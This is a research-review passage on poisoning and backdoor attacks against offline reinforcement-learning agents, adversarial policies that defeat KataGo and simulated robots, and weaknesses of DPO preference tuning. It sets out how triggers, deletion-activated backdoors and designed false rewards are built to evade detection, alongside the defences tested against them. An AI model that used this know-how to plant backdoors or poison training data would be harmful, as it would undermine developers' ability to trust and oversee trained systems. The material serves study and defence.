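A sequence that is rare in the data can still decide the outcome of every run. Suppose 1% of the steps in a driving dataset show how to take a sharp bend, and every route contains one such bend. If an attacker alters those steps to look like driving straight ahead, 99% of the data are unchanged, but the agent no longer has a good example of the bend. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to steering sharply there, because that action is now missing from its data. It drives straight ahead instead, as in the altered steps, and fails on every route.

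Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for looking at sequences instead of single steps. If a policy takes each of five actions twice as often as the behaviour policy did, the whole sequence is 2⁵ = 32 times as common under that policy as in the data. Their worst-case bound on the error in value estimates grows with this ratio, but it doesn't predict how much reward an agent will lose.

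Their experiments support only part of this explanation. Altering rare sequences did more harm than altering random ones or those with high estimated values, which suggests that rarity matters. But imitation, which uses neither value estimates nor pessimism, lost about as much as CQL. Deleting the rare sequences also did less harm than altering them. If missing coverage were the only cause, deletion should have been about as harmful, so the altered records probably did some harm by teaching the agent wrong behaviour.

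There is also little evidence that consecutive steps are especially important. Altering five consecutive steps in each chosen sequence reduced a CQL agent's reward by 85%, and altering scattered steps reduced it by 83%.

### False rewards that pessimism cannot ignore

Li and colleagues trained pessimistic agents on simple false rewards, such as zero at every step, and the agents often still behaved well. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) designed false rewards to mislead pessimistic agents.

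The attacker doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use, but assumes that it is pessimistic and will find nearly the best policy among those the dataset covers. Such a victim will learn whichever covered policy the rewards favour, so the attacker finds a bad policy that the data cover and changes the rewards to make it look better than the good ones.

Suppose a good policy earns 10, a bad one earns 3, and the algorithm may output a policy up to 1 worse than the best. The false rewards then have to change the difference between the two policies' returns by more than 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. Raising the bad policy's apparent return by 4.5 and lowering the good one's by 4.5 would be enough, since they would then appear to earn 7.5 and 5.5, respectively.

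Xu and colleagues limited both the change to any one reward and the total change. They set the limits to match a much simpler attack, which flips the sign of a random 30% of the rewards. The table gives D4RL scores.

| Dataset and algorithm | True rewards | Random flips | Designed attack | All rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
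| Hopper, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The designed attack lowered the average score from 81 to 55, while random flips lowered it to 69. But random flips did more damage than the designed attack in the last row, and so did an attack adapted from online learning in the fourth row, where it reduced the score to 1.7.

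The Walker2d medium data come from a single partly trained policy, and flipping every reward only lowered the agent's score from 81.8 to 67.7. Li and colleagues described this effect, which arises because such data contain few bad policies for an attacker to promote. The medium-replay data come from many stages of training, and two of the three agents trained on them lost 60% or more of their score to the designed attack. Broader data made offline agents more robust to failing motors, but they may give this kind of attacker more bad policies to promote. The comparison is only suggestive, because each dataset was tested with just one algorithm.

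### Damage that appears during fine-tuning

Testing before deployment is likely to reveal an attack that makes an agent perform badly. In *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024) therefore designed false rewards that leave performance intact after offline training but lower it once the agent starts learning online.

The attack raises the agent's value estimates, including those for actions missing from the data. If all the estimates rise by the same amount, the agent's choices don't change. Suppose an action in the data is worth 10 and a missing action is worth 0, and a conservative algorithm estimates them at 10 and 4. If the false rewards add 8 to both estimates, they become 18 and 12, and the agent still takes the action in the data.

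Online learning then corrects only the estimates for actions that the agent takes. As the agent repeats the familiar action and receives its true reward, the estimate for that action falls from 18 towards 10. Once the estimate falls below 12, the unfamiliar action looks better, so the agent switches to it and earns 0. The agent behaves well until then, and the new data that trigger the failure are untampered.

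The same process can eventually repair the damage, because the agent learns the true value of the unfamiliar actions by trying them. The review version of *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* therefore states the attacker's goal as making the initial drop as large and as long as possible. A long drop might matter much more when the agent drives a car or treats a patient than when it plays a game.

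The attacker in that version changes the rewards of 2% of the recorded steps and needs no access to the victim's networks. Yu and colleagues tested the attack on a simple grid game and three simulated robots, and report a significant drop in performance during fine-tuning, with little sign of trouble beforehand. A developer who sees the drop might not suspect an attack, because Lee and colleagues showed that performance can also drop at the start of fine-tuning when nobody has tampered with the data.

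### Where small changes do the most harm

Recent work has tried to do the same damage with smaller changes to the data. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some records influence training far more than others. They measure a record's influence by the difference between the agent's current value for an action and the target in the Bellman update. If the current value is 50 and the target is 50.5, the record hardly changes the network, but a target of 80 changes it a lot.

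They compared four attacks on a CQL agent for Walker2d, which earned 3,718 when trained on clean data. In the setting with the most damage, the agent earned:

- 3,152 after random noise in randomly chosen records
- 2,129 after changes in a harmful direction to randomly chosen records
- 929 after such changes to the records with the largest errors
- 681 when the size of each change was also proportional to the record's error

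Most of the extra damage therefore came from choosing which records to change and in which direction, and only a little from adjusting the size of the changes. In one of the seven settings, equal-sized changes did slightly more harm than proportional ones. IQL was much less vulnerable and never lost more than a third of its return. The paper reports detailed results only for Walker2d, and it claims that the changes evade detection but reports no detection test.

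*CS-GBA*, a technical report by Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (January 2026), uses the same idea to plant a backdoor by tampering with 5% of the training data. The attack keeps its harmful actions close to recorded ones so that a conservative algorithm is less likely to reject them. The trigger is an unusual combination of readings that are each within their normal range. The table shows a CQL agent's average return on Walker2d.

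| When the trigger appears | BAFFLE, 10% of the data | CS-GBA, 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,402 | 3,430 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 |
| 20 steps in a row | 2,175 | 1,791 |

The choice of records mattered. When they were chosen at random, a trigger every 10 steps lowered the return only to 2,972. The attack is also weaker than the second row suggests, because halving the trigger's frequency almost removed its effect. The attacker can't easily fix this by poisoning more of the data. With 10% poisoned, the agent's return fell to 2,382 even without a trigger, which a developer might notice.

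### A backdoor that a deletion request strengthens

*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays weak until someone deletes part of the training data. Privacy law can entitle people to have their records removed, and a company that has trained a model on those records may also have to remove their influence from the model, a process called machine unlearning. The simplest method is to retrain without the deleted records.

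Their attacker contributes two sets of records. Both pair the trigger with a high reward, but the action is harmful in one set and normal in the other. The normal set offsets the harmful one during training, so the trigger has less effect. The attacker later asks the company to delete the normal set. When the company complies, only the harmful association remains, and it becomes stronger.

Wang and colleagues tested three algorithms on Hopper and Walker2d, showing the agent the trigger for up to 10 consecutive steps. With TD3+BC on Hopper, the trigger lowered the agent's score by 173 points before the deletion and by 934 after it. When the same number of clean runs was deleted instead, the trigger lowered the score by 244, so the larger loss depended on which records were deleted. The trigger's effect grew after the attacker's requested deletion in all six combinations of algorithm and task.

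The backdoor was not always well hidden before the deletion. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26%. With BCQ on Walker2d, the return with the trigger present hardly changed after the deletion, from 1,822 to 1,777, while the normal return rose from 1,716 to 2,654, so the gap grew mostly because normal performance improved. The researchers also chose the mix of records separately for each combination of algorithm and task, which would be harder for a real attacker who did not know the victim's algorithm.

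The attack depends on the provider tracking each batch and letting a contributor delete one batch while keeping another. Deleting everything from that contributor would also remove the harmful records.

### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Records changed | What changes in them | What has to happen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE | 10% | Observations, actions, rewards | The trigger appears |
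| Backdoor in racing demonstrations | 2.3% | Observations | The trigger appears |
| CS-GBA | 5% | Observations, actions, rewards | The trigger appears |
| UBA-ORL | Up to about 15% | Observations, actions, rewards | The provider deletes a batch and the trigger appears |
| Removal of rare sequences | 1% | States and actions, slightly | Nothing |
| Rewards designed against pessimism | As much total change as flipping 30% of rewards | Rewards | Nothing |
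| Rewards that cause harm in fine-tuning | 2% | Rewards | The victim learns online |

These attackers don't need access to the victim's training process, but most need to see the whole dataset, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their attack. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see and alter only part of the dataset. An attacker with access to 1% of the Walker2d data reduced a CQL agent's reward by 70%, compared with 86% for an attacker with access to all of it.

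All these experiments ran in simulators, so they show what tampered data can do but not how often anyone could tamper with real data. The requirements are easiest to meet for public datasets, because whoever publishes or maintains a dataset can see and change all of it. Users can compare their copy with the publisher's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but this reveals only changes made after publication.

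Hospital records are harder to tamper with, because an attacker would need permission to edit them or control over the copy that researchers receive. The records usually don't contain a reward, so researchers calculate one from outcomes such as survival. To change the reward, an attacker would have to falsify those outcomes or interfere with the calculation. A backdoor would work only if its trigger later appeared in a patient's measurements, so an attack that needs no trigger is more plausible in a hospital, although a malicious insider might be able to carry out either.

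Shared robot data fall in between. Each laboratory controls the recordings it contributes, and one laboratory might realistically supply 1% or 5% of the total. Showing a trigger to the trained robot is harder. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to place a marker in front of a camera or interfere with a sensor, and that robots with several sensors can reject physically inconsistent readings. Gong and colleagues suggest a small sign on the road as a trigger, but they tested a patch that stayed in one corner of the image. A real sign would move and grow in the image as the car approached.

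### Detection and robust learning

Gong and colleagues tested two methods that look for poisoned records by their effect inside the trained network. One of them, activation clustering, was right about only 5% to 19% of the records it flagged, on average, for the three robots. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time if a tenth of the records were poisoned. On the driving data, where the trigger was a visible patch, activation clustering identified every poisoned record with a CQL agent but none with a BCQ agent trained on the same data. A third method, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, succeeded with two of 36 agents.

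Detection is also difficult when there is no trigger. Zhou and colleagues report that a standard anomaly detector could hardly distinguish their altered records from clean ones. They suggest three defences, which they did not test: generating extra data for rare situations, filtering out implausible sequences and penalising uncertainty about whole sequences. Wang and colleagues, who also did not test a defence, recommend checking an agent's behaviour immediately before and after each deletion. This would help only if the check includes the trigger or something close to it.

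Corruption-robust learning aims to limit the damage from records that may be false. According to Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Ye and colleagues (2023) designed such algorithms and proved guarantees for them, but tested them only against random attacks. Random attacks are a weak test, since random flips lowered the average score in the table of false rewards by 15%, while the designed attack lowered it by 32% under the same limits. An algorithm that withstands random flips may not withstand a designed attack, unless its proof covers the amount and type of change involved.

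### What a certificate promises

Certificates can cover poisoned data as well as the disturbed observations discussed in the last section. One way to get such a certificate is to split the data among several policies and let them vote. Wu and colleagues applied this approach to offline reinforcement learning in 2022 with COPA.

Suppose a driving dataset contains 5,000 recorded runs. The defender divides them into 50 groups of 100 and trains a separate policy on each group. In one situation, 32 of the policies vote to brake and 18 vote to accelerate, so the car brakes. Each run belongs to only one group, so a poisoned run can change at most one vote. If an attacker poisons six runs, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the car still brakes. Poisoning seven could produce a tie. The decision is therefore certified against any change to six or fewer runs.

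Six runs are only 0.12% of this dataset. Poisoning 1% of it would affect 50 runs, enough to reach every group, and the certificate would no longer provide any guarantee. With more groups, each poisoned run could affect a smaller share of the votes, but each policy would learn from fewer runs. If there were 500 groups, each policy would have only 10 runs, which might not include a sharp bend. Simple voting also works only when there are few possible actions. It would fail for a robot's joints because two policies will almost never choose exactly the same forces.

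A guarantee for one decision does not cover a whole run, because a single changed action can lead to situations where the votes are closer. COPA therefore also calculates a lower bound on the total reward. According to Qiu and colleagues, the more recent *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees performance against local corruption of the data.

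Even a certificate that allows for a lot of tampering only compares the agent with one trained on the same data without the tampering. Like the guarantees for pessimism, it does not cover a change in the environment after training.

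## Opponents that lead game-playing agents into unfamiliar positions

Unlike an offline agent, an agent that learns by acting can correct its own overestimates. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, learned this way from tens of millions of games against itself, and with enough search it plays far better than any human. KataGo should have few gaps left in its experience if learning by acting were enough to close them.

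An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make one particular agent fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial policies that beat the Go program KataGo in almost every game, even though human amateurs could beat those policies. Unlike the attacks on observations, this attack leaves KataGo with an accurate view of the board and only influences which positions come up.

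### How KataGo learns from itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

KataGo usually also searches before it moves. It follows a promising line of moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet considered, and the network evaluates that position. Each pass through this process is a "visit", and after a set number of visits KataGo plays the move that the search ranks highest. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked is about as strong as a top-100 European professional. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

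In self-play, KataGo plays both sides. Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimated chance of winning towards the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so each round of training tends to produce a stronger network for the next round of games.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's self-play can fall short of this because a mistake loses the game only if the opponent exploits it, and the opponent uses the same network. If the network wrongly evaluates a certain formation as safe, the opponent rarely attacks it, so the games contain little evidence that the formation is weak.

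### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. The attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo doesn't learn during the attack. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access.

The adversary starts as a random network and trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, since the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches for a move, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play would use the adversary's own network for both sides, which would predict KataGo's moves poorly.

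The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first plays an early version from KataGo's training history. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

With enough training, this method might simply produce a better Go player, so Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, describes how a team member who is a novice at Go convincingly beat the strongest adversary. The adversary was at some disadvantage in that game because it was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

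### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for territory where those stones remained. KataGo could have removed them, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too and won with the points from its corner.

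The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 days on a single V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched with only eight visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games if it modelled KataGo's search exactly and 15% if it didn't.

The weakness was easy to remove. The researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while moves could still affect the score, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the attack on the protected program and found a more serious weakness.

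### The ring that KataGo fails to save

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an opposing group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group, which has few liberties and cannot be defended, and an amateur would almost always do so. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring, which decides the game.

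For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%. It often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing rule added | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 visits | No | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | No | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | No | 72% of 50 |

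More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most games with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so the error persists until the search looks far enough ahead to find the capture itself. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help.

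Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and far more than training the passing adversary took. An attacker who only wants to win can copy the finished strategy instead of training an adversary.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that are stronger than any human. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices and should win practically none of these games. It also predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which made the task harder.

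Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

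David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The attack works against separately trained programs, which suggests that the weakness comes from something they share. They all learned mainly through self-play and probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board.

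### Runners and wrestlers that do better without seeing their opponent

Large rings are rare in normal play, but that doesn't prove their rarity caused KataGo's blunder. An earlier experiment with simulated robots tested the role of unfamiliar observations more directly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against agents that had learned by self-play to run past a blocker, take or save penalty kicks, or wrestle. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, and the adversaries trained for only 20 million.

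In the running game, the adversary plays the blocker. It falls to the ground and lies in a contorted position, never standing up or trying to block. The runner usually falls over without the adversary touching it.

The researchers then hid the adversary from the runner by fixing the adversary's observed position at a typical starting value. Everything else, including the adversary's policy, stayed the same.

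| Opponent | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the adversary. A runner that couldn't see the adversary won 99% of the time. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way. The pattern was similar but less clear in the other games.

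Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity during games against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the activity in other games was under that model. Activity against the adversary was the least probable, which is evidence that the adversary pushed the networks' activity outside its usual range.

But an opponent that moved at random produced activity that was only slightly more probable, and it won less than 1% of games in running and wrestling, as did an opponent that didn't move at all. In the penalty game, these two opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone may account for much of the failure there. In running and wrestling, unfamiliarity was not enough, and the change had to be chosen for its effect, as with small disturbances to Walker2d's sensor readings.

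The attack also had limits. In wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than a normal opponent did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues see this as a sign that agents are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe, though four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple.

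Training the runner further against the adversary lowered the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first but used a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path. The extra training may have protected the runner against confusing observations while leaving it open to physical obstruction.

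### Three defences for Go

A similar contest followed in Go, where Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. One of their standards was "human robustness", which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at well-chosen moments, could reliably turn its losses into wins. None of the defended programs passed, since an amateur knows to capture the group inside the ring.

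KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it for a further 1,155 processor-days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues' adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. After the developers added positions from that attack too, another adversary won 75% against the May 2024 network by using a larger, more elongated ring.

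The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve a ring. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would then need to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that was effectively lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

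For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between improving the adversary and improving KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. It had also become weaker in general, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from.

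The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The researchers trained it from scratch by self-play and estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move.

The table shows how often the adversary won against each program. The older attack refers to the original cyclic adversary, except in the nine-round defence, where it refers to all the adversaries from earlier rounds.

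| Defence | Older attack | New attack | New attack, KataGo searching more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | 0% | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | A few percent | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the new attacks in the table again used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences would hardly matter to a human defender.

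The defences made attacks harder. Training the adversary in the second row took 26% as much computing as training its victim. Another adversary, which took 5%, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. But a developer who had tested only the older attacks would have concluded that all three defences worked.

### Too few examples or the wrong kind of network

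In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu offers an explanation of the blunder. A convolutional network has to pass information across the board between neighbouring positions. It can count a long group's liberties by adding each stone's liberties to the count from one side and passing the total on. For example, if the count from the east is three and the stone has one more liberty, the count passed to the west is four.

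This way of counting works for a line of stones, even one with branches, because the count eventually reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the count can include the same liberties twice. Suppose KataGo's ring and the opponent's group inside it each have two liberties, none of them shared, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo has to start capturing the inner group at once to save the ring. If the network counts the ring's liberties as four, there seems to be time to play elsewhere, but doing so loses the ring.

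When Wu edited such positions to break the ring, the misjudgement disappeared, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed the same parts in a similar way. These results link the error to the ring itself, though they don't show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. Wu says he is over 70% confident in the general explanation.

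His explanation also depends on how rarely large rings in danger of capture occur in normal games, which he estimates at fewer than 0.1% of them. A method of counting that fails only on rings is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games, so self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one. Training likewise put little pressure on the Pong agents to follow the ball instead of the opponent's paddle.

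The effect of adding the hand-written positions supports the idea that rarity mattered. Within two months, Wu saw the network's evaluations of many ring positions change dramatically. A network that couldn't represent rings at all should not have improved so much. But more examples didn't teach it to handle rings in general. After more than a year of such training, it still lost to a new kind of ring.

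The effect of changing the network is harder to interpret. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that also contained transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the one with transformer layers. The convolutional network's weakness also suggests that the problem can arise without self-play, since large rings are rare in human games too.

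However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the old attack, an even smaller share than the mixed network lost, but an adversary trained against the transformer won 78%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness and that self-play is a likely one, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Their transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo, so its training games probably contained far fewer rings.

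A commenter in the discussion with Wu suggested that both causes could operate together. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then forget this while learning to avoid them in another, so the attacker could keep moving from corner to corner indefinitely. The nine-round experiment fits only part of this account. The final program had learned to handle each kind of ring it met without learning what they had in common, but it had not forgotten the earlier kinds, since it still beat the adversaries from every earlier round.

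The mismatch between self-play and the attacker's games was therefore a cause of KataGo's losses, but its effect depended on how the network generalised. Ostrovski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about passive agents in Atari games. Learning by acting gave KataGo excellent coverage of the positions that its own style of play produces, but the attacker won by leading it into other positions.

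### KataGo since 2025

KataGo's public training has continued. According to its training site, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, and a larger network joined the self-play that April. KataGo has also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often.

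No one appears to have published an attempt to train new adversaries against these networks, so it is unclear whether rings still defeat them. Greater strength in normal games is weak evidence that they are safe, since the earlier versions were already superhuman. An April 2025 entry in KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes Go networks in general as weaker with very large groups and races to capture. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* also lists circular groups among the things that are still difficult for Go programs.

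Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. They also suggest training against varied opponents instead of copies of the same agent, which might uncover weaknesses like the ring without a separate attacker.

They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is in use, so that an attacker can no longer practise against a fixed target. This would be hard to accept in a car or a hospital. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults.

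## Language models tuned on fixed preference data

Whereas KataGo played its own training games, a language model can learn from responses that people compared before training began. In preference tuning, each example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on a fixed set of such pairs.

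*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as offline reinforcement learning in a broad sense, because the data are fixed and the model doesn't explore. In this description, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, after which the task ends, and the language model is the policy, which gives every possible response a probability. The main thing missing from the data is how people would judge responses they were never shown, since the task involves no physical conditions such as friction or a worn motor.

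The same method can train agents that act over many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) tunes a research agent on about 21,000 pairs of sessions, treating each whole session as one response. The aim is to avoid the cost of online learning.

### The DPO loss

Preference tuning usually assumes that each response has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends on the difference:

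P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The language model then generates responses, and an algorithm such as PPO trains it to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before tuning. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

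DPO skips the reward model. For the policy that is best under this penalised objective, the reward of a response equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the tuned model gives the response and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. Substituting this into the formula for the raters' choices gives the loss for one pair:

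loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives each response a probability of 10%. The loss is about 0.69 before tuning. If tuning changes the probabilities to 20% for the preferred response and 5% for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22. But it also falls to 0.22 if they change to 2% and 0.5%, since only their ratio matters. In that case, the model gives 97.5% of its probability to responses outside the pair.

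### Three responses and one comparison

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this, with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which a rater preferred response 1 to response 2.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
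| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the tuned model gives response 1 a probability of *a* and response 2 a probability of *b*, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever *b* is 0 and *a* is positive. The second policy in the table therefore has zero loss, although 90% of the time it gives a response that nobody rated. PPO can't produce this policy, because the penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model would never give.

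The contrast with PPO depends on the reference model giving response 3 a probability of exactly zero. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define DPO so that it also excludes responses with a reference probability of zero, and an ordinary language model gives every response a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gave response 3 a probability of 0.02 and split the rest equally. The DPO loss would still be zero for the same policy. But PPO's penalty would be finite, so PPO could also reach that policy if its reward model overrated response 3. With β = 0.1, the reward model would only need to rate response 3 0.54 above response 1.

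The example shows that the loss permits such a policy, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses to each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also gave some unseen responses scores that were too high, but the penalty kept their probabilities low.

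### How this differs from overvalued actions

The offline Hopper agents overvalued actions missing from their data. DPO has a similar weakness, since the preference comparisons it trains on do not directly limit the probability of an unrated response.

However, DPO learns no separate value function, has no Bellman update that could pass an error from one state to another, and never searches for the action with the highest estimate. Probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability that the rated responses lose goes to other responses, and how the network generalises determines which ones gain. In this respect, DPO is closer to the passive Atari agents that failed even when Ostrovski and colleagues trained them without bootstrapping.

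The trained policy still defines an implied reward, β log(π / π_ref). Response 3, with a reference probability of 0.02, has an implied reward of about 3.8β, compared with −1.6β for the response the rater preferred. The implied reward therefore overestimates response 3, even though no network was trained to estimate values.

### Offline and online tuning compared

In online DPO, the current model generates new responses during training, a reward model or answer checker ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this with offline DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. For offline DPO, the original model generated all the responses before training. The paper also tested GRPO, an online method that compares each response's reward with the average for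 a group of responses.

They trained separate models on maths problems and on ordinary chat requests. In the table, the maths scores are percentages of correct answers, and GPT-4o judged the chat responses.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 (maths) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
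| DPO, generating model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

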